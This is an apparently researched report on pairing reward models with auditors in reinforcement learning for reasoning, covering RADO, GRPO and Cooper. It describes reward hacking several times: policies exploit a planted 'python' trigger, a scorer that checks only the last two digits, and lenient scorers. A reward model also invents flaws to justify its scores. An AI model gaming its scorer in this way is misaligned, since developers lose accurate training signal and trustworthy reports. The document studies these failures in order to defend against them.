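# Training a reward model and an auditor together in reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the risk of self-reinforcing bias

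## Policies, reward models and auditors in reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models now rely on it to improve reasoning in mathematics, programming and science. The model being trained to solve problems, called the policy, writes out a solution. For some problems, a program can score the solution by comparing the final answer with an answer key. For many others, a second language model, the reward model, does the scoring. Because the reward model makes mistakes, a third model, the auditor, can check its scores. Some systems, such as RADO, train all three in turn.

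Suppose the problem is to find the original price of a coat that costs £80 after a 20 per cent discount. The answer is £100, because £80 is four fifths of it. The policy instead adds 20 per cent to £80 and answers £96, in a few tidy lines. The reward model receives the problem and the solution and returns a score, say 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor receives the problem, the solution and the score, and judges whether the solution deserves that score. If it subtracts 20 per cent from £96, it gets £76.80 instead of £80, and it can cancel the reward. It may also make the same mistake as the reward model and let the reward stand.

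*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to turn a language model into a reward model. One converts the model's internal state directly into a number, which serves as the score. The other asks the model a question, such as whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.

The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, calls any automatic scorer a verifier, whether it is a program or a model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves that word for scorers that are guaranteed to be sound, such as proof checkers, and calls the others judges. An auditor built from a language model is a judge under the second definition.

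### How training uses a solution

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects worked solutions from people or a stronger model and trains the policy to give a higher probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in them. This needs no score, but it gives the policy only examples to imitate and none to avoid. For their maths system STILL-1, Jiang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model write the solutions, discarded those with wrong answers, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter policy on the rest.

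Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds the examples to avoid. Its data are preference pairs: two outputs for the same input, one marked better. To build them, Jiang and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem from the policy, marked them against the answer key, and kept only problems with both right and wrong solutions. They then paired the right solution that their reward model scored highest with the wrong solution that it scored highest, so that the bad example in each pair was nearly right. For a problem $q$ with better solution $s^+$ and worse solution $s^-$, the loss that training tries to reduce is

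$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(s^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^+ \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(s^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^- \mid q)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a solution, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy, the reference model, gives to it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. At the start the two models give the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the better solution and halves that of the worse one, with $\beta$ at 1, the expression in brackets becomes log 4, $\sigma$ turns that into 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

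DPO can train an auditor as well as a policy. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same loss to a model that decides between the answers of several agents, using pairs of correct and incorrect choices made on the same evidence. In both uses, the direction of training depends entirely on which member of each pair is labeled better, so swapping the labels reverses it.

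Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works from scores, and from fresh attempts by the policy as it currently stands. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a cheaper variant of proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm that needs an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO gets its point of comparison from the policy's other attempts at the same question. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers, the reward model gives them rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage:

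$$A_i = \frac{r_i - M}{D}$$

Here $M$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $D$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that answer, and a negative one lowers it. The algorithm limits this change in two ways. It caps how much a single update can improve the training objective by moving away from the policy that wrote the answers, and it adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

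Suppose the policy tries the coat problem four times and answers £100, £96, £96 and £64, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, and the population standard deviation, which divides by four, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. The right answer, £100, has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. After the update, the policy is a little more likely to divide by 0.8 and a little less likely to add 20 per cent.

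Now suppose the reward model rejects the correct £100 solution and accepts one of the wrong £96 solutions. The rewards are again a single 1 and three 0s, so the advantages are the same four numbers, but now the accepted wrong solution gets +1.73 and the correct one gets −0.58. The formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is true, so GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, as Gupta and Joshi note. If the reward model accepts all four answers, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not discourage a policy that always makes an accepted mistake.

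In the paper that introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues acknowledged that the training methods they compared all raise or lower token probabilities according to the reward, without allowing for errors in it. They pointed out that even in PRM800K, a dataset of solution steps carefully labelled by trained annotators, roughly 20 per cent of the labels are wrong.

### Right answers, sound reasoning and two kinds of error

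Another attempt at the coat problem might treat a 20 per cent discount as £20 off and calculate the original price as 80 + 20 = £100. The answer is right, but the reasoning confuses per cent with pounds. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so this solution gets full marks. A process reward scores each step and can penalise the mistake.

In the process version of GRPO, Shao and colleagues normalised the step scores across the group and gave each token the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. A policy of 1.3 billion parameters did better with this reward than with the outcome reward on two maths benchmarks. Training a model to score steps requires step labels, which Jiang and colleagues judged very hard to annotate, so they trained their reward model on whole solutions. They also describe an automatic method in which a model continues from a given step many times and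 the step is labelled by whether the continuations reach the right answer. These labels still depend on the outcome, so "£20 off" would be labelled correct because it leads straight to £100.

A model rewarded only for correct answers can still produce mostly valid reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports an audit of 1,768 solutions to logic problems, all with correct final answers, from a model trained this way. Of some 89,000 steps, 94.6 per cent followed logically. At most 10.6 per cent of the solutions failed a strict test of whether the reasoning supported the answer, and some of those were sound but skipped steps. A comparison model trained directly on correct proofs did better, with 98.2 per cent of its steps valid. Rewarding only the answer probably works better on these problems than on simple arithmetic word problems, because a long logical deduction is harder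 to get right by luck.

False acceptance means rewarding work that is wrong, and false rejection means withholding reward from work that is right. Whether giving the "£20 off" solution full marks is a scoring error depends on what the developer wants to reward. It is correct if the developer wants right answers but, as Gupta and Joshi observe, a false acceptance if the developer wants valid reasoning.

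Write $a$ for the share of wrong work that a scorer accepts and $b$ for the share of right work that it rejects. With rewards of 0 and 1, right work earns $1 - b$ on average and wrong work earns $a$. The difference between them is the signal available to training:

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a language-model scorer had an $a$ of 33.6 per cent and a $b$ of 16.2 per cent, so its $J$ was about 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on the same problems and rejected 10.4 per cent of right ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. In theory, a policy learns more slowly as $J$ shrinks, stops learning when $J$ is zero, and gets worse when $J$ is negative.

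Checkers with the same value of $J$ can still pose different risks. In Rad's code-generation experiments, which Gupta and Joshi's survey summarises, a policy trained with $J$ at 0.3 scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, against 20.8 with no errors. That gap is modest because the errors were random. It becomes much larger when the policy can discover what triggers a false acceptance. Egashira and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, planted a flaw in a checker so that the word "python" triggered a false acceptance, and the policy's accuracy on arithmetic ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a sound checker. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the policy gets no better at the intended task. A false acceptance of this sort reinforces a bad answer each time the policy repeats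 it, whereas a false rejection wastes a good example.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reproduces the effect with GRPO and then tests an audit against it. The policy had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the scorer checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a correct ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the scorer accepted 99.4 per cent of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When training included an audit of accepted answers, 97.2 per cent were correct. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers still gave 95.2 per cent, so an auditor need not examine every answer. Because the right answers in this task are easy to compute, the experiment is much better evidence about how many answers to audit than about what happens when the auditor is wrong.

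*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) recommends a scorer that is too strict over one that is too lenient. In its experiments, policies hacked the lenient scorers, while the strict ones only weakened the training signal. The main measurements come from one 4-billion-parameter model on one family of tasks, so the direction of this difference is better established than its size.

### Why a fixed reward model becomes less reliable

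Developers train most reward models once and then leave them unchanged, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of the field. The reward model learned to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones on its training data, but the policy keeps changing. Each update moves the policy towards solutions that score well, including those that do so by mistake, and the policy soon writes solutions unlike any in that data. The reward model's accuracy on the old solutions is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. Researchers have measured checkers getting worse as the models they check improve.

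The problem is older than reasoning models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the true score. People compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on those predictions while new comparisons kept arriving. The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, using the game's own score instead of human judges. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training.

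*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the decline. Human labels were too expensive for so many runs, so a large "gold" reward model, instead of people, labelled the comparisons used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. As a policy trained against a proxy model, its gold score rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO). Larger proxy models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. Penalizing the policy's drift helped no more than stopping training early.

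Training for reasoning later moved largely from learned preferences to answers that a program can check, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the amount of optimisation a reward model can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons it was trained on.

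An obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's current outputs. Shao and colleagues did this with GRPO. They built new training sets from the policy's latest samples, mixed in 10 per cent of older data, and then continued training the policy against the updated reward model. Two rounds improved the results, the first more than the second. Jiang and colleagues also describe refining their policy and reward model in alternation. This is co-evolution, repeated training in which each model's outputs help to make the other's next training data.

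With retraining, the reward model learns mainly from solutions that the policy produces, and those solutions need labels. In both of these maths systems, the labels came from known correct answers. These answers are outside evidence, meaning information that the trained models did not produce. Without an answer key, the labels have to come from people, another source such as a calculation, or the models themselves.

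Suppose the training labels come from the models, and the reward model and the auditor both accept £96 for the coat. The solution then enters the next training set marked as correct. This starts a self-reinforcing bias loop, in which the retrained reward model scores "add the percentage back" more highly, the policy uses the method more often, and the training data contains fewer of the £100 solutions that might have exposed the mistake. The central division in Chen and colleagues' survey rests on the same dependence, separating systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator from systems that also change their own criteria and have nothing fixed outside them. An auditor can interrupt the loop only when it rejects the £96 that the reward model accepts, and whether it does so depends on where its own training labels came from.

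## The case for an auditor corrected by human experts

RADO's corrections come from human experts outside the training loop. Tan and colleagues, who presented the system at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, name self-reinforcing bias as a risk of this kind of training and use the experts to contain it. The experts correct the auditor on hard cases rather than marking each of the policy's answers. The auditor's labels are used to retrain the reward model, which in turn trains the policy, so a few expert judgements can influence many rewards.

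Having human experts correct an auditor is worthwhile only if auditing is easier to learn than reasoning, so that a good auditor needs fewer expert labels than a good policy does. Otherwise, the experts might as well teach the policy directly.

### Why auditing should be easier to learn

Tan and colleagues argue that the auditor should need less training than the policy, because a single local error invalidates a proof. The policy has to learn to avoid every mistake, while the auditor only has to learn to find one.

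A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. A policy that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps, completes a 20-step proof without error only 36 per cent of the time. If one of its failed proofs contains three errors, and an auditor has a 50 per cent chance of noticing each one independently, the auditor notices at least one, and so rejects the proof, 87.5 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, a mediocre auditor can supervise a fairly good policy.

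*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) expresses the same intuition with a graph. Each node is a state the reasoning might reach, and each arrow is a valid inference from one state to the next. A model writing a proof has to find a path from the premises to the conclusion among many paths that don't reach it, while a model checking a proof only has to confirm that each arrow on the proposed path exists.

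The argument is much stronger for rejecting work than for accepting it. An auditor needs to find only one error to reject a proof, but it must check every step to accept one. If the failed proof contains one error instead of three, the same auditor misses it half the time and wrongly accepts the proof. Checking every step also creates more chances for false alarms. An auditor that wrongly objects to 2 per cent of sound steps will accept only 67 per cent of sound 20-step proofs.

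It also matters whether the error lies in a single step. A legal analysis can apply a rule correctly in every sentence and still fail because it omits an exception that defeats the rule. The auditor can find this error only with information about the exception, which is most of what the policy needed to avoid it. Tan and colleagues tested RADO on law and finance, where such omissions are probably more common than in the short proofs that motivate the argument.

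### How well people and models audit

People seem to find auditing easier than solving problems themselves. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates work on multiple-choice questions at three levels. At the lowest level, participants answered the question. At the next, they read two other people's answers, with their working, and wrote a critique that ended in an answer. At the highest, they read two answers and two critiques before answering. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.29 per cent to 82.50 and then 90.62 per cent, while the time per question stayed at about 15 minutes.

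Part of that rise comes from pooling more people's work. A critique of critiques draws on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much effort as five direct answers. A majority vote among direct answers that took the same effort was already 81.81 per cent accurate. At equal effort, the advantage of auditing is therefore about 9 points instead of 24, which is still substantial.

Models benefited much less from the same procedure. Wen and colleagues found that critiques by current models, and critiques of those critiques, struggled to beat the models' first answers. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, received one right and one wrong input, it reached the right answer in 55.5 per cent of critiques and 55.7 per cent of critiques of critiques. When both inputs were wrong, the figures were 1.1 and 1.6 per cent. This test is harder than RADO's, where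 the auditor only has to reject a bad verdict, not supply the right answer. But the results suggest that a model reading two confident mistakes tends to accept them.

RADO starts from a smaller model of the same family, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is a poor auditor of difficult mathematics without further training. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models had written to olympiad problems, then had 29 models label the same steps. They averaged each model's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-5 scored 86.53 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 48.82. Combining this average with a second summary score, the harmonic mean of the same two accuracies, shows that the small model accepted about 84 per cent of the correct steps and caught about 13 per cent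 of the incorrect ones. Pandit and colleagues describe this as the general failing of weak verifiers, which mark nearly every step as correct. The model may do better on RADO's material, since olympiad proofs are harder than most questions about contracts or company accounts, but an auditor that misses most errors gains little from the fact that one error refutes a proof.

But RADO's claim is about learning, so it matters more how far training can improve a model of this kind. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the same models in two ways. One rewarded the model for solving maths problems, and the other for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right, with labels from an answer key and equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch. They then had each model judge solutions written by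 a different model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 45.58 to 62.31 per cent after training as a judge, but only to 45.95 per cent after training as a solver. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training as a judge raised accuracy from 64.46 to 69.50 per cent, but training as a solver raised it almost as much, to 68.84 per cent.

These results support the view that a small model can learn to check, but they also suggest that checking and solving are less separate than RADO's argument assumes. At 7 billion parameters, training a model to solve problems improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge did. The model that Chen and colleagues trained only to judge solved an average of 38.4 per cent of problems across six benchmarks, compared with 38.9 per cent for the model trained to solve problems. Both kinds of training ran for 1,000 steps, so the experiment does not show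 that judging takes fewer examples to learn.

### The cost of rejecting at the first error

If one error refutes a proof, the obvious way to audit it is to check it several times and reject it as soon as any check finds an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule. In the best version, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error.

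When GPT-5-mini checked each of 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions once, it rejected 8.3 per cent of the correct proofs and accepted about 34 per cent of the flawed ones (the second figure is inferred from its combined score). With up to seven checks per proof, it rejected 15.0 per cent of the correct proofs and accepted 18.4 per cent of the flawed ones. The training signal $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, therefore improved from about 0.58 to 0.67.

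How much harm a strict auditor does depends on how many of its objections are unfounded. Huang and colleagues read samples of the proofs that their method had rejected but the benchmark's graders had passed. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, they judged two to be nonsense, and in nine the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. Of 20 by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, they judged 18 to be nonsense. An auditor built on a 7-billion-parameter model is likely to raise unfounded objections too, at least until someone corrects it, so RADO's experts need to look for false rejections as well as false acceptances.

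### The precedent in DeepSeekMath-V2

RADO justifies its approach by citing an earlier system in which one model checked another's criticism. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a policy to write proofs, which have no answer key. They had mathematicians score a sample of proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a reward model to list the problems in each proof and predict its score. The model's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.

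The scheme rewarded the reward model for a correct score, whether or not the explanation was correct. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it assumes its conclusion. A reward model that gives it 0 but cites a division by zero that isn't in the proof still earns full reward. Over many proofs, training can then produce a reward model that scores proofs accurately but justifies the scores with errors that aren't there.

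The researchers closed the loophole with an auditor, which they call a meta-verifier. Mathematicians graded a set of the reward model's analyses, again at 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the problems were real and justified the score. The auditor learned to reproduce those grades. The team then multiplied the reward model's reward by the auditor's grade, so an invented problem could reduce the reward to zero. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the reward model predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. The rise in grades is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because the same auditor supplied both the grades and the reward. The grades would also rise if the reward model had merely learned to write analyses that this auditor grades highly.

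From this work, Shao and colleagues concluded that reviewing problems someone else has identified is easier than finding them from scratch, and that models need fewer examples to learn to do this. This is the most direct support for RADO's premise, but it is an observation from their annotation work, not a controlled comparison. It is also a narrower claim than the argument about proofs. An auditor given a specific complaint can check the problem it describes, but one told that a proof has no problems has to search the whole proof, and this second case is where false acceptances get through.

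Another finding supports using a separate auditor rather than having the policy check itself. In DeepSeekMath-V2, a policy asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to declare the proof correct even when the reward model could easily find flaws.

In the last two rounds of training, the DeepSeekMath-V2 team replaced human annotation entirely with repeated analyses and audits by models, and reported that the resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Tan and colleagues instead keep experts involved as they retrain the models.

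### RADO's training procedure

RADO first trains the reward model and the auditor, each on its own set of 2,000 questions. This gives each model basic competence at its job before either starts to learn from the other.

The reward model then judges each of the policy's answers eight times. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, the eight verdicts can differ in their scores and in their rationale, the written explanation of the scores, and some may include a mistake that others miss. Suppose the reward model detects a particular mistake in 30 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, at least one of the eight verdicts will include the mistake 94 per cent of the time, but a majority will include it only 6 per cent of the time. A majority vote would therefore usually discard the verdicts most worth learning from. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues'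 finding that majority voting barely improved the verification of proofs.

Next, the auditor labels the verdicts as sound or unsound. These labels determine the preference pairs, each of which contains a sound verdict and an unsound one on the same answer, with the sound one marked better. The paper's text attributes the labels to the reward model at this point, but the context implies that they come from the auditor. That reading also makes more sense, because a reward model that labelled its own verdicts would be training on its own judgments.

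If the auditor labels six of the eight verdicts sound and two unsound, the verdicts can form up to twelve pairs of one sound and one unsound verdict, but if it gives all eight the same label, they form none. So if the reward model makes the same mistake every time and the auditor never detects it, this stage doesn't correct it.

Developers had trained checkers on pairs before RADO. *V-STaR* (2024) reports that applying DPO to right and wrong solutions from a policy retrained over several rounds produced better verifiers than the method then in common use. That system had feedback on which solutions were correct. RADO pairs verdicts instead of solutions, and it needs an auditor because an answer key cannot show whether a verdict's explanation is sound.

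The system then selects hard cases for the human experts to correct. Some selection is unavoidable, since one answer to each of 2,000 questions would already produce 16,000 verdicts. The choice of cases also determines which mistakes the experts can see. For instance, a rule that selected cases where the verdicts disagree would send the experts many close calls and few of the mistakes on which all eight verdicts agree.

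The auditor retrains first, on its earlier data plus the newly corrected cases, so it is less likely to forget older corrections as it learns the latest ones. The reward model retrains next. This order makes sense because the reward model learns from audits, and an auditor already trained on the experts' corrections is less likely to pass on its old mistakes.

RADO runs this cycle between the reward model and the auditor twice. It trains the policy with GRPO only after the second round, using the reward model's scores.

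### What each model sees

The reward model receives the correct answer along with the work it scores, so it should rarely misjudge the final answer. Most of its mistakes should concern the reasoning. For example, it might accept a bad argument because the conclusion matches the correct answer.

The auditor receives only the reward model's scores and rationale, not the correct answer, and has to decide whether the rationale justifies the scores. If it also received the answer, it might learn to approve every verdict that matches it, and would then add nothing to the information the reward model already has.

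The disadvantage is that the auditor does not see the policy's solution. It can notice when the rationale contradicts itself, relies on a false rule or fails to support the score, but it cannot tell when the rationale misdescribes the solution in a plausible way. The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* could check for such errors because it read the problem and the proof as well as the reward model's analysis.

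RADO also departs here from the argument that justifies it. A reader who has the proof can refute it by finding one bad step, but RADO's auditor has only a description of the work, which will usually omit any error that the reward model overlooked.

### The reward for the policy

The policy's reward is a product of three factors:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{reasoning}} \times R_{\text{answer}}$$

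The first factor depends on whether the output follows the required layout, the second on the quality of the reasoning and the third on the final answer. Because the factors are multiplied, a zero in any of them makes the whole reward zero. For example, an output with the right layout, worthless reasoning and the right answer has factors of 1, 0 and 1, so its reward is 0, whereas averaging them would give 0.67.

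The difference matters for solutions that are right by luck. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the coat problem: a sound solution that reaches £100, the "£20 off" solution that also reaches £100, and two wrong solutions that reach £96 and £64. If the reward depends only on the answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives both £100 solutions an advantage of +1, which reinforces the confusion between per cent and pounds as strongly as the correct method. If the reward is the product instead, and "£20 off" gets a reasoning score of 0, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The sound solution then gets an advantage of +1.73 and the lucky one gets −0.58.

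That result depends on the reward model giving the bad reasoning a low enough score. If it gives "£20 off" half marks for reasoning, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the lucky solution's advantage is about +0.30, so training would make it more common. The answer key can't prevent this, because the answer is right. Only a more accurate reasoning score can, and that score is the part of the reward that most needs an auditor.

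Because the reward is a product, a single undeserved zero for reasoning also cancels the reward for a correct solution, however good the rest of it is. As the reward model becomes stricter, it must also become more accurate, or the policy will lose many of its best examples.

### A liability clause

Tan and colleagues use a question about a liability clause to illustrate how the three models work together. In a similar example, invented for this report, a contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, except for breaches of confidentiality. The question is whether the limit applies if the supplier leaks the customer's secrets. It does not, because of the exception.

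The policy answers that the limit does not apply, and explains that courts never enforce limits on liability. The answer is right, but the explanation is wrong because courts often enforce such limits, and it leaves out the exception. If training reinforced this explanation, the policy would give the wrong answer when a customer complained about late delivery, which the exception does not cover.

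The reward model detects that the answer matches the key. In one of its eight verdicts, it gives full marks for both answer and reasoning, on the grounds that the solution correctly applies the rule against limits on liability. In another, it gives full marks for the answer but none for the reasoning, because the solution never mentions the exception for confidentiality.

The auditor reads the scores and rationales. It should reject the first verdict, because its rationale relies on a legal rule that does not exist, and approve the second, because its rationale supports its scores. The two verdicts then form a preference pair, with the second marked better. After training on pairs like this, the reward model should be less likely to score a bad argument highly because its answer is right. When GRPO later trains the policy, the product reward will be higher for solutions that rely on the exception.

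The auditor may instead have the same bias as the reward model and judge cases as if courts never enforced such limits. It would then approve the first verdict, and if it also rejected the second, the pair would train the reward model to prefer the wrong verdict. A lawyer would reverse the labels, and the correction would enter the auditor's training data. This outside evidence can interrupt the bias loop only if the case reaches the lawyer.

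A different mistake would be harder for the auditor to catch. The reward model could give full marks and a rationale that falsely describes the solution as relying on the exception for confidentiality. Because that rationale is legally correct and fits the scores, an auditor given only the scores and rationale cannot detect that it misdescribes the policy's argument.

### Results with and without the auditor

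Tan and colleagues compared RADO with its base model and with several variants trained without an auditor. LegalBench is a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and FinQA consists of questions that require calculations from companies' financial reports.

| Benchmark | Base model | Best variant without an auditor | RADO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 73.86 | 77.33 | 81.11 |
| FinQA | 66.79 | 76.72 | 81.52 |

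RADO gained 7.25 points over the base model on LegalBench and 14.73 on FinQA, but any reasonable training on legal and financial questions might help. The comparison with the best variant without an auditor is more informative. RADO beat that variant by 3.78 points on LegalBench and 4.80 on FinQA. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, RADO made about a sixth fewer errors than that variant on LegalBench and about a fifth fewer on FinQA.

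The auditor accounts for about half of the total gain on LegalBench but only a third on FinQA. The form of the questions may explain this difference. A FinQA answer is usually a number, which is hard to reach by faulty reasoning, so a reward model with access to the correct answer provides a good signal. Many LegalBench tasks have only a few possible answers, so the policy can often reach the right one by chance, and a good signal depends more on judging the reasoning correctly.

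These figures are good evidence that RADO's full procedure works better than the same kind of training without an auditor, but they do not separate the auditor's effect from that of the experts who correct it. Removing the auditor also removes the audit labels that the experts correct, so the extra 4 or 5 points come from the two together, and perhaps also from the tools and the teacher model, whose effects Tan and colleagues examined in separate ablations.

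The scores are also indirect evidence about the bias loop, because a policy can become more accurate overall while one particular mistake becomes more common. Measuring the loop directly would require tracking individual mistakes from round to round and counting how often the reward model and the auditor both accepted them.

The results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, are harder to use because the paper gives two baselines, 75.36 and 62.40. A trained model that scored 70, for example, would be 5.36 points below the first and 7.60 points above the second. Differences in the prompt or in the selection of questions can produce a gap this large, so both figures could be correct, but a claim of improvement on MMLU means little unless the baseline and the trained model were tested under the same conditions.

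## The case for updating the reward model without human labels

Expert labels become harder to get as the policy improves. Shao and colleagues relied on mathematicians in the early rounds of training DeepSeekMath-V2, and found that labelling by hand took more time as the problems grew harder and the errors subtler. A reward model that needs new expert labels after every change in the policy therefore takes more expert time to maintain with each round. The alternative is to update it with evidence that doesn't require new expert labels. Developers can mark new solutions against an answer key, filter out doubtful judgements, and have a model check the same work many times.

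### Models that score themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both policy and reward model. They argued that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by how well people judge, and that a frozen one cannot improve along with the policy. Their model writes several responses to an instruction, scores them, and trains with DPO on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring responses. After three rounds, Llama 2 70B outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares responses to chat instructions. The model also became better at scoring responses.

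That improvement in scoring was a side effect, because the training pairs contained only responses. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added pairs of judgements. The model rated some of its own judgements above others and trained on those pairs too. RADO's pairs of verdicts follow the same pattern, with a separate auditor and human experts added. Meta-Rewarding used no additional human feedback, and its judgements came to agree more closely with people's. It also needed a new technique to control length, because responses tend to grow much longer when a model trains on AI feedback.

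When another team repeated the method, the gains shrank after the first round. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of Meta-Rewarding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 23.1 per cent to 34.2 in the first round, then to 36.4 and 37.5 in the next two. Existing self-rewarding methods also performed poorly on mathematics, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). Later designs for reasoning still updated the judge during training, but trained it on something other than its own judgements.

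### Cooper and the answer key

An answer key remains useful throughout training because it can be used to grade solutions written after the key. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used one to update the reward model at every training step.

A program that compares each answer with the key can replace the reward model, but such programs are sensitive to layout. Hong and colleagues tested one, Math-Verify, on 549 correct and 549 incorrect solutions. It accepted only 15 of the incorrect solutions but rejected 204 of the correct ones, often because it could not extract the answer. Qwen3-4B, a small language model that also saw the correct answers, rejected only 6 correct solutions but accepted 58 incorrect ones.

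The language model scores better than the program on the measure $J$, which subtracts both error rates from 1, at 0.88 against 0.60. But a developer choosing training examples needs the accepted solutions to be correct, and 96 per cent of those the program accepts are correct, compared with 90 per cent for the language model. Cooper therefore uses a learned reward model to score the policy's solutions and the program to choose the examples for updating that model.

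Each training step begins with the policy writing 16 solutions to each problem. The reward model, which sees the problem and the correct answer, scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. Cooper then builds a preference pair for the reward model:

1. For the positive example, it picks at random one of the 16 solutions that the program accepts.
2. For the negative example, it asks an assistant model to rewrite that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer.
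3. The program checks the rewritten solution. If the answer still matches the key, the assistant tries again.

With the coat problem, the positive example might divide £80 by 0.8 to get £100, and the rewritten version might add 20 per cent and get £96. The reward model then trains to reduce the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(R(q, a, s^+) - R(q, a, s^-)\right)$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $q$ the problem, $a$ the correct answer, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ the positive and negative examples. The loss is 0.69 if the two examples get the same score and 0.13 if the positive example scores two points higher. When none of the 16 solutions passes the program's check, Cooper skips the problem, so the reward model learns nothing from problems that the policy always fails.

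The negative examples are the weaker half of this design. In the test above, 28 per cent of Math-Verify's rejections were wrong, so a rejection is weak evidence that a rewritten solution is incorrect. Such mistakes are rarer here because the assistant is instructed to produce a wrong answer. A more serious limit is that every negative example is an edited copy of a correct solution, so if the policy finds a trick that gets wrong answers accepted, that trick never appears as a negative example. Updating may still help because both solutions in a pair tend to share the policy's current style, which teaches the reward model not to treat that style as a sign of a correct answer.

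Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 maths problems and averaged their scores over five benchmarks:

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.93 | 38.50 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.17 | 24.80 |
| Cooper | 58.02 | 42.69 |

(The paper prints 38.91 for the Qwen model with the fixed reward model, but the five scores in that row average 29.17.)

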